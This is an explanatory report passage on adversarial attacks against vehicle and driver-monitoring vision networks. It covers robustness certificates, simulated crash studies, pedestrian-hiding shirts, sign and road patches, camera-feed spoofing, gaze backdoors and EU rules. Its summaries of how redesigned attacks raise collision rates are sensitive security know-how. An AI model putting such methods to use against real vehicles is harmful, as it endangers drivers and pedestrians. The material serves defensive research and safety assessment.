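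Smoothing is slow because it runs the network many times. Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, avoid this by building a network whose output can change by at most $L$ times the change in its input. If a pixel's top class leads the next one by a margin $m$, an attacker needs a perturbation of at least

$$R=\frac{m}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

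to change that pixel's label. To flip several pixels with a total budget of ε, the attacker must satisfy $\sum_k R_k^2\le\varepsilon^2$. For example, if every pixel has a radius of 0.01, a budget of 0.1 can flip at most 100 of them, because 100 × 0.01² = 0.1². Massena and colleagues sort the correctly labelled pixels from weakest to strongest and count how many the attacker could afford.

They compared the two methods on Cityscapes pictures of 1024 × 1024 pixels:

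| Certified radius | Method | Pixels certified as correct | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Limited-change network | 81.8% | about 0.1 seconds |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.1% | 62 seconds |
| 0.17 | Limited-change network | 77.3% | about 0.1 seconds |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.8% | 63 seconds |

The new method is about 600 times faster but loses some certified accuracy. Massena and colleagues cite a more elaborate smoothing method that took 1,204 seconds per picture.

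These budgets are much smaller than they look because the radius limits the combined size of all the changes, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. A 1024 × 1024 colour picture has about 3.1 million values, so if an attacker changes them all equally, a radius of 0.1 allows each to change by only about 0.014 on the 0 to 255 scale. Changing every value by 1 is enough to destroy a normal network's segmentation, and that change is about 70 times too large for the guarantee to cover.

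A pixel's guarantee covers every attack goal within its radius, because the attacker can't change the pixel's label. But a guarantee that 81.8% of all pixels stay correct doesn't protect pedestrians, whose pixels could be among the remaining 18.2%. Massena and colleagues' method can also limit the share of a single class's pixels that the network misses, which is what a pedestrian test needs. On endoscopic images, at a radius of 0.1, they could guarantee only that the network would miss no more than 61% of polyp pixels. They give no such figure for pedestrians. They also left out transformers, because standard attention layers have no fixed limit on how much their output can change for a given change in input.

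### Guarantees against patches

A printed patch can change pixel values by any amount, so a guarantee against patches applies only to those up to a certain area. One way to get such a guarantee is to mask parts of the picture. The developer chooses a set of masks such that any patch within the size limit fits completely under at least one of them, then segments the picture once with each mask applied.

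Suppose the network labels a certain pixel as person in every masked copy of the clean picture. If an attacker adds a patch, at least one mask hides it completely. That masked copy is unchanged, so the network still labels the pixel as person there. The attacker therefore can't make all the copies agree on a wrong label, and any disagreement is a warning.

Chiang and colleagues proposed the first certified patch defence, for image classifiers, and *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022) extended such guarantees to segmentation. Masking is harder to use in segmentation because the network also has to label the pixels under the mask. A mask that covers a distant pedestrian removes all direct evidence of that person, so the network may label the masked copies of the image differently even without an attack. Small pedestrians are therefore probably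 among the hardest objects to certify, and assuming a larger patch makes the problem worse.

### Proving that landmarks stay inside a region

For landmarks, a useful guarantee is that they can't move too far. Luo and Liu (2026), in *From Decoupled to Coupled*, prove this for detectors that take the highest point of each heatmap:

1. The user supplies a picture and several altered versions of it. The proof will cover every weighted average of these pictures.
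2. The software computes a set that contains all the heatmaps the network could produce for them. To keep the calculation manageable, this set usually also contains heatmaps that the network could never produce.
3. The user describes the allowed landmark errors with linear inequalities.
4. A solver searches the set for heatmaps whose highest points violate at least one inequality.

If no such heatmaps exist, the detector is provably robust for those pictures. If the solver finds some, the result is inconclusive, because the network might never produce them.

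Earlier methods checked each landmark separately. For example, *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024) gives each keypoint its own permitted error, depending on how much it affects the estimated pose of an object. Separate limits can be too strict. If an application can tolerate a combined error of 6 pixels across two landmarks, limits of 3 pixels each would guarantee that, but they would also reject a harmless case in which one landmark moves 5 pixels and the other stays still. Luo and Liu's method checks the combined limit directly, and they report high verification rates even with strict limits under which separate checks fail.

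The same method could rule out the goal of pushing landmarks out of a box. If the box runs from $a$ to $c$ horizontally and from $b$ to $d$ vertically, the user requires

$$a\le x_i+\delta x_i\le c,\qquad b\le y_i+\delta y_i\le d$$

for every landmark $i$ that starts inside it. Here $(x_i,y_i)$ is the true position and $(\delta x_i,\delta y_i)$ is the error. About 31 landmarks probably started inside the box in Qiu and colleagues' experiment, which would give 124 inequalities. If the solver finds no violation, none of the covered pictures can push even one of these landmarks out, no matter how the attacker searches.

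The landmarks could still move within the box. An attacker can make an open eye look closed by moving the upper eyelid only a few pixels, so a proof that rules out this attack would need much tighter limits. The calculation would also be large, because the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for every heatmap cell. For 68 heatmaps of 64 × 64 cells, that is 278,528 variables, although Luo and Liu have ways to reduce the number.

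The choice of pictures in step 1 matters just as much. If the user supplies a face with and without glasses, the weighted averages show the same face with more or less transparent glasses. SemanticAdv, the attack by Qiu and colleagues, blends hundreds of thousands of features separately, so its pictures would generally fall outside that set, as would most pictures altered by faint noise. The proof would hold only for the weighted averages, so the attack could still work.

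## What do the results imply for vehicles and other safety-critical systems?

Nobody appears to have tested whether an attack on street segmentation or face landmark detection leads to a crash or a missed alarm. Researchers have run such tests for related tasks, such as detecting stop signs, following lanes and planning a path. In those experiments, the network's errors sometimes caused a crash but often had no effect, depending on how the rest of the vehicle handled them.

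### From a missing pedestrian to a late brake

A segmentation error in an automated vehicle causes harm only if it persists through all the later processing steps. Typically, software groups the camera's output into objects, and a tracker follows each object from frame to frame. A fusion step compares the result with data from other sensors, such as radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A planner then chooses a path and speed, and a controller works the brakes and steering.

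A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres per second. If its camera delivers 30 frames per second and the network misses a pedestrian for 10 frames, the car travels 13.9 × 10/30 = 4.6 metres before it can react. If the pedestrian comes into view 20 metres ahead and the car brakes at 6 m/s², it needs another 13.9²/(2 × 6) = 16.1 metres to stop, so it would travel 20.7 metres in total and hit the pedestrian.

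| Frames missed | Distance lost | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 m | Stops 3.9 m short |
| 10 | 4.6 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 10 km/h |
| 20 | 9.3 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h |
| 30 | 13.9 m | Hits the pedestrian at about 39 km/h |

The calculation leaves out the time the brakes take to build up force. The first eight missed frames only use up the spare distance, and each missed frame after that raises the impact speed. If the pedestrian had come into view at 40 metres, even 30 missed frames would have left room to stop.

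### Why hiding a sign in most frames may achieve nothing

The best evidence on how errors pass through a whole driving system concerns object detectors. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) printed stop signs with published attack patterns and filmed them from 45 to 4 metres away. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then reproduced those misses in a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers.

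The strongest attack hid the sign in 71% of frames, averaged over the distances. The car still stopped at the line in every run at 25, 30 and 35 mph, under both this attack and the other four.

The attack did not cause most of that 71%. The detector never found even ordinary signs beyond 20 metres, and by the same average it missed ordinary signs 66% of the time. Other attacks did hide signs that the detector would otherwise have found, but mostly at long distances. At 15 to 20 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, the detector still found the sign in 90% of frames under one of these attacks.

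The tracker also keeps following an object through short gaps in detection. With the settings of Apollo, Baidu's driving software, it starts to follow an object after four detections in a row and drops it after six misses in a row. If an attack hides an object in half of all frames at random, the chance that a given run of six frames is all misses is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. At a 90% success rate, the chance is 53%. Real misses tend to cluster, which makes long gaps more likely than this calculation implies, but an attack that works half the time is still much less than half as dangerous as one that always works.

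However, a tracker can't help with a pedestrian who steps into view when the attack is already running, because it has no existing track to continue.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to focus on the distances at which a detection still affects braking. The car ran the stop line in 72% of trials on average, up from zero. The original attacks had failed largely because their designers had optimised them for the wrong distances, a mistake a determined attacker could correct.

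The same study tested a patterned T-shirt meant to hide a pedestrian. The table shows how often the simulated car hit the pedestrian, averaged over three detectors.

| Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

This is the closest anyone has come to measuring the harm from an attack that hides a pedestrian. However, the researchers added the patterns to real footage digitally, and they give no collision rate for a plain shirt. Some of the crashes at higher speeds may have happened even without the pattern, because the detector would have seen the person too late. The result also applies only to detectors, not to segmentation.

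### It is easier to stop a car than to steer it

Few evaluations use closed-loop tests, in which the vehicle acts on the network's output and its movement changes what the camera sees next. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, reviewed 53 papers on the security of driving systems and found that only about a quarter of the evaluations covered the whole system. The review lists two attacks on camera segmentation, by Nakka and Salzmann and by Nesti and colleagues, and both teams measured only the network's output.

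In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) used patches to attack three complete driving programs in the CARLA simulator. The networks in these programs turn camera images into driving commands or into waypoints, the points the car should pass through next. A patch on the road made all three programs stop the car. In the program they examined in most detail, neither a patch of random noise nor an adversarial patch made without accounting for lighting stopped the car.

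Steering attacks fooled the networks but failed to move the cars out of their lanes. In the driving program TCP, the patch made the network aim left into oncoming traffic, but a rule that checks steering against the GPS route overrode it. The attack worked only after Wong and colleagues switched the rule off. In another program, NEAT, the car followed its normal course even without the rule, probably because of the controller that turns waypoints into steering. The GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

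Faking an obstacle may be more practical for an attacker than faking a road. Many checks can flag an unexpected turn as an error, but a cautious vehicle would reasonably stop for anything that looks like an obstacle.

GPS rules don't prevent all steering attacks. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes an attacker who drives in front of the victim and shows patches on the back of their own vehicle, changing them as the victim responds, which a printed poster can't do. In simulation, this led the victim to the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. An older attack on lane detection, *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), used a 5.4-metre-wide patch on the road to make a simulated car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck.

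Extra sensors help only if the software uses them well. *AD²* (2026) tested two driving programs, Transfuser and Interfuser, that combine cameras with lidar. Attacks on the camera images still degraded their driving in closed-loop simulation, even when the attacks disturbed only some of the frames.

### When the planner's error is the measure of success

Other studies feed the attacked network's output to a planner but don't have a car drive the planned path. Among these, the attacks most similar to those on segmentation target online map construction, in which a network draws lane lines and road edges from camera images. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the share of unsafe planned paths rose from 10% to 21% with a patch and to 27% when a light blinded the camera. So roughly half of the unsafe paths in the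 patch test would have been unsafe without the patch.

*Systematic Discovery of Semantic Attacks in Online Map Construction through Conditional Diffusion* (2026) made natural-looking changes to the pictures, such as adding shadows. The attack removed 58% of detected road boundaries. In 33% of scenarios, the planned path then crossed a boundary that the network had detected in the clean picture. The paper also counts 52% of paths as unsafe, but its definition covers any path that the planner scores worse than the one from the clean picture, which could include a harmless detour.

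Success rates for planners can be as misleading as those for networks. In *Off the Rails* (2026), an optimised patch succeeded every time against four planners on one recorded drive. Over all the recorded drives, patches of random texture were also counted as successful in 42% to 55% of cases, although they lowered the driving score by at most half a point. A collision rate is more informative, and for one planner it stayed below 4% even with the optimised patch.

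### Emergency braking needs its own sensor

If an attack fools the network, the outcome depends heavily on whether the emergency brake uses the same data. Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, simulated this with OpenPilot, software that steers and controls the speed of ordinary cars under a driver's supervision. They inserted errors directly into the network's output, matching the size of errors that earlier patch attacks had produced. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a successful attack, not how often attacks would succeed.

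In some runs the software overestimated the distance to the car ahead by 10 to 38 metres. In others it misjudged the curve of the road, or made both errors at once. Without protection, every run ended in an accident. The table shows the share of accidents that each protection prevented.

| Protection | False distance | False curve | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who reacts in 2.5 seconds | 40% | 48% | 69% |
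| Emergency brake using the corrupted data | 19% | 40% | 26% |
| Emergency brake with an independent sensor | 100% | 41% | 42% |

The braking rule explains the contrast in the first column. The system calculates the time to collision by dividing the distance to the car ahead by the closing speed. At 50 mph, it starts to brake when that time is below 5.9 seconds and brakes fully when it is below 2.3. Suppose the car ahead is 19 metres away and travelling at 30 mph. The true time to collision is 2.1 seconds, so the system should brake fully. With 38 metres added to the distance, the calculated time is 6.4 seconds and the system doesn't brake at all.

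Protections can also interfere with each other. For the combined errors, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but adding the emergency brake and a check on unsafe commands reduced this to about 50%, because the brake overrode the driver's steering.

Attacks are only one threat to a system like OpenPilot, which also crashed in 12 of 120 unattacked runs. Ten of those crashes were among the 20 runs in which the car ahead suddenly stopped.

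### What tests on real cars have shown

*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, May 2026) comes closer to real driving, though its attack targets a later step than segmentation. The study ran trajectory predictors on an Audi Q8 at three junctions in Ingolstadt. Each predictor received 97 numbers describing the car's motion, the lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted where the car should go, but the predictions did not control the brakes or steering. The attack altered the input numbers, as if someone had already corrupted the car's perception.

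Without the attack, the predicted end point was within about 9 centimetres of the true one. A ten-step attack moved it by 5 to 8 metres. The attack could change each input number by at most 0.05, but the effect of that change depends on the number's unit. For a position, it presumably means 5 centimetres. For lane curvature, if measured per metre, it turns a straight road into a bend with a radius of 20 metres. Some of the large errors may therefore be reasonable predictions given a badly wrong description of the road.

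The evidence on cars on sale concerns traffic signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) showed that altered signs could consistently fool the sign recognition of one commercial car on the road. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four popular car models with patterns computed on public networks. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two, both against the stop-sign display of the same car, worked in all three attempts. The papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 52%.

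After detecting a sign for a single second, three of the four cars also kept it in memory for at least a minute, until they had passed its location. An attacker must therefore succeed at every moment when such a car might detect a sign in order to hide it, but needs to succeed only once to make the car detect a sign that isn't there. If the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign, an attack that works 90% of the time at each one hides the sign throughout with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. An attack that has only a 10% chance of inventing a sign each time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

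This memory wouldn't protect pedestrians as well because, unlike signs, they can move, so a car can't assume that a person it saw a minute ago is still in the same place. The tests also took place at 5 mph in sunshine, and none of them involved segmentation.

### From eyelid landmarks to a drowsiness alarm

For driver monitoring, the path from a wrong landmark to a wrong decision is shorter. Many drowsiness detectors use the eye aspect ratio (EAR), which Soukupová and Čech introduced in 2016. It compares the height of the eye opening with its width:

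$$\text{EAR}=\frac{\lVert p_2-p_6\rVert+\lVert p_3-p_5\rVert}{2\,\lVert p_1-p_4\rVert}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_4$ are the corners of the eye, $p_2$ and $p_3$ lie on the upper lid, and $p_6$ and $p_5$ lie below them on the lower lid. The ratio falls towards zero as the eye closes. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) uses this ratio to detect drowsiness, and a system in the conference volume *Artificial Intellgence* (2021) combines it with blink rate. Other systems also check for yawning and nodding, according to the survey *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021).

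As another illustration, suppose an open eye is 40 pixels wide and both gaps between the lids are 12 pixels. The EAR is (12 + 12)/(2 × 40) = 0.30. A typical threshold for a closed eye is 0.2, which corresponds to gaps of 8 pixels. An attacker who moves the two upper points down by 5 pixels lowers the EAR to 0.175, so the software classifies the eye as closed.

This would barely change the average error. If the outer corners of the eyes are 120 pixels apart, moving the four upper-lid points (two per eye) by 5 pixels adds at most 0.25 percentage points to the NME of a 68-point detector. Good detectors have an NME of about 3% without an attack, or 3.6 pixels in this picture, so ordinary errors are already nearly as large as the movement that matters. But errors on the upper and lower lids partly cancel when both shift the same way, and software can smooth the ratio over time.

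Whether an attacker can trigger or silence the alarm also depends on how the software counts frames. Suppose the alarm sounds after the software detects closed eyes in 45 frames in a row (1.5 seconds). An attacker has to make the eyes look closed in all 45 frames to cause a false alarm, but may need to make them look open in only one frame out of every 45 to silence a real one, if that restarts the count. Measuring the share of time that the eyes are closed would remove this weakness.

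No published experiment appears to have tried either attack on a landmark-based alarm, though Yao and colleagues' success with X-rays makes such attacks plausible.

### Attacks on gaze and drowsiness detection

Gaze estimation, which predicts where a person is looking, offers better evidence. In *Vulnerability of Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked four networks with full access to their weights. They tried to make each network report a gaze 45 degrees up or down and 45 degrees to one side. The table shows how far, on average, the reported gaze remained from that target for three of the networks.

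| ε | Full-Face | RT-GENE | Gaze-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3° | 14.6° | 49.2° |
| 8 | 1.0° | 7.0° | 40.2° |
| 16 | 0.9° | 3.5° | 26.9° |
| 64 | 0.6° | 1.3° | 1.6° |

With a perturbation of ε = 4, which is hard to see, the attacker could control Full-Face's output almost exactly. The attack succeeded on Gaze-Net only when ε was large enough to allow obvious noise. The output of the fourth network, CA-Net, stayed about 37 degrees from the target even at ε = 64. The attack treated CA-Net's separate face and eye inputs independently, so a better-coordinated attack might get closer to the target.

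A distraction warning depends on the reported gaze. An attacker who can move it by 45 degrees should also be able to move it from a phone in the driver's lap to the windscreen. But Xu and colleagues worked with stored pictures, taking up to about a thousand steps on each, and didn't connect the networks to a warning system.

Backdoors are more practical in a vehicle cabin because the driver can wear the trigger. *SecureGaze* (2025) studies gaze estimators with backdoors triggered by physical objects, such as white tape on the face, and proposes a defence that worked against six such attacks. Seven defences borrowed from image classification did not work.

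*Adversarial Robustness and Feature Impact Analysis for Driver Drowsiness Detection* (2023) attacked drowsiness detectors directly, changing data from drowsy drivers until the detector classed them as awake. Those detectors use variations in heart rate, so the results don't show whether such an attack would work on detectors that use eyelid landmarks.

### A safety defect, or a minor risk?

Some people regard these weaknesses as a safety defect, however unlikely an attack may be. A network that misses a pedestrian because of an invisible change to the image has a fault that its designers didn't intend and can't fully describe. Every car of the same model may also run the same weights, so one universal pattern or backdoor could affect the whole fleet at once, and safety calculations that treat failures as independent would be wrong.

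Later attacks have also undermined past reassurances. Shen and colleagues cite a 2017 paper which held that there was no need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. Two papers demonstrated successful physical attacks the following year. Similarly, the stop-sign attacks went from 0% to 72% success after a redesign.

The opposing view is that redundancy, motion and lack of access make attacks a minor risk compared with ordinary failures. An attacker has to gain access to the car's images or put a large pattern in the right place, and the pattern then has to work at changing distances on a network the attacker doesn't know. Data from other sensors, the tracker and the route may contradict the false output. OpenPilot also crashes without an attack when the car ahead stops suddenly, and someone who wants to cause a crash could drop an object on the road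 instead.

Access to a car's camera feed is easier to get than it may seem, though an attacker who has it hardly needs adversarial noise. *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network* (2024) shows how an attacker inside a car's network could insert false patches into the images sent from the camera to the driver-assistance computer, for example to stop a truck and rob it. The paper's defence, which randomly changes the width of each frame and checks that the camera applied the change, would help against both false images and adversarial noise.

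The two sides partly disagree about whether an adversarial weakness predicts ordinary failures. The evidence that it does is poor. Transformers handled fog and snow better than other segmentation networks but still failed badly under attack, so a developer can't use one test in place of the other. This weakens the first argument for calling an adversarial weakness a defect, but not the argument that a whole fleet could fail together.

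Printed attacks on a moving car's segmentation network currently seem more likely to be a minor risk than a serious one, because posters have had only local effects and attacks have erased pedestrians only in digital images. This judgement assumes that the car has an independent way to detect people, and it could change if posters were tested on a transformer-based network.

The protections are much weaker in some other uses. An attacker targeting a fixed surveillance camera does not have to handle a changing view, and one who tampers with a stored X-ray does not have to fool a second sensor. In a car's cabin, the attacker may be the driver, who has physical access, a steady position in front of the camera and a motive to silence the warnings, but would probably try a simpler method first, such as wearing sunglasses.

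### What do the rules require?

The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires two kinds of driver monitoring. Since July 2024, all new cars, vans, trucks and buses have needed a drowsiness warning, which can rely on signals such as steering instead of the driver's eyes. Since July 2026, they have also needed an advanced distraction warning. Delegated Regulation 2023/2590 requires this system to warn a driver who looks down for more than 3.5 seconds at 50 km/h or above, or for more than 6 seconds between 20 and 50 km/h. The tests check that the warning works in normal use and include no adversarial images.

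UN Regulation 155 addresses attackers by requiring a manufacturer to run a certified cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type, reduce them and test that the measures work. The EU has applied it to all new vehicles since July 2024. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably treat an adversarial poster as a threat of this kind, but the regulation doesn't prescribe a test for one.

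ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is voluntary guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Developers who follow it work out the safety requirements for each AI component, support their claims with evidence, and choose which tests to use.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to the subject, requiring high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Developers must address attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. These requirements were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for those built into regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed an amendment that would delay the dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

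However, Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars. Vehicles have their own approval rules, and the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules. Software that finds landmarks on X-rays or outlines polyps can fall directly under Article 15 as part of a medical device.

None of these rules specifies a test for moving landmarks, erasing pedestrians or any of the other attack goals. A manufacturer could meet the wording by testing average accuracy under noise. A more useful test for a car would be to run an erasure attack and check whether the vehicle still detects each person in time to stop.
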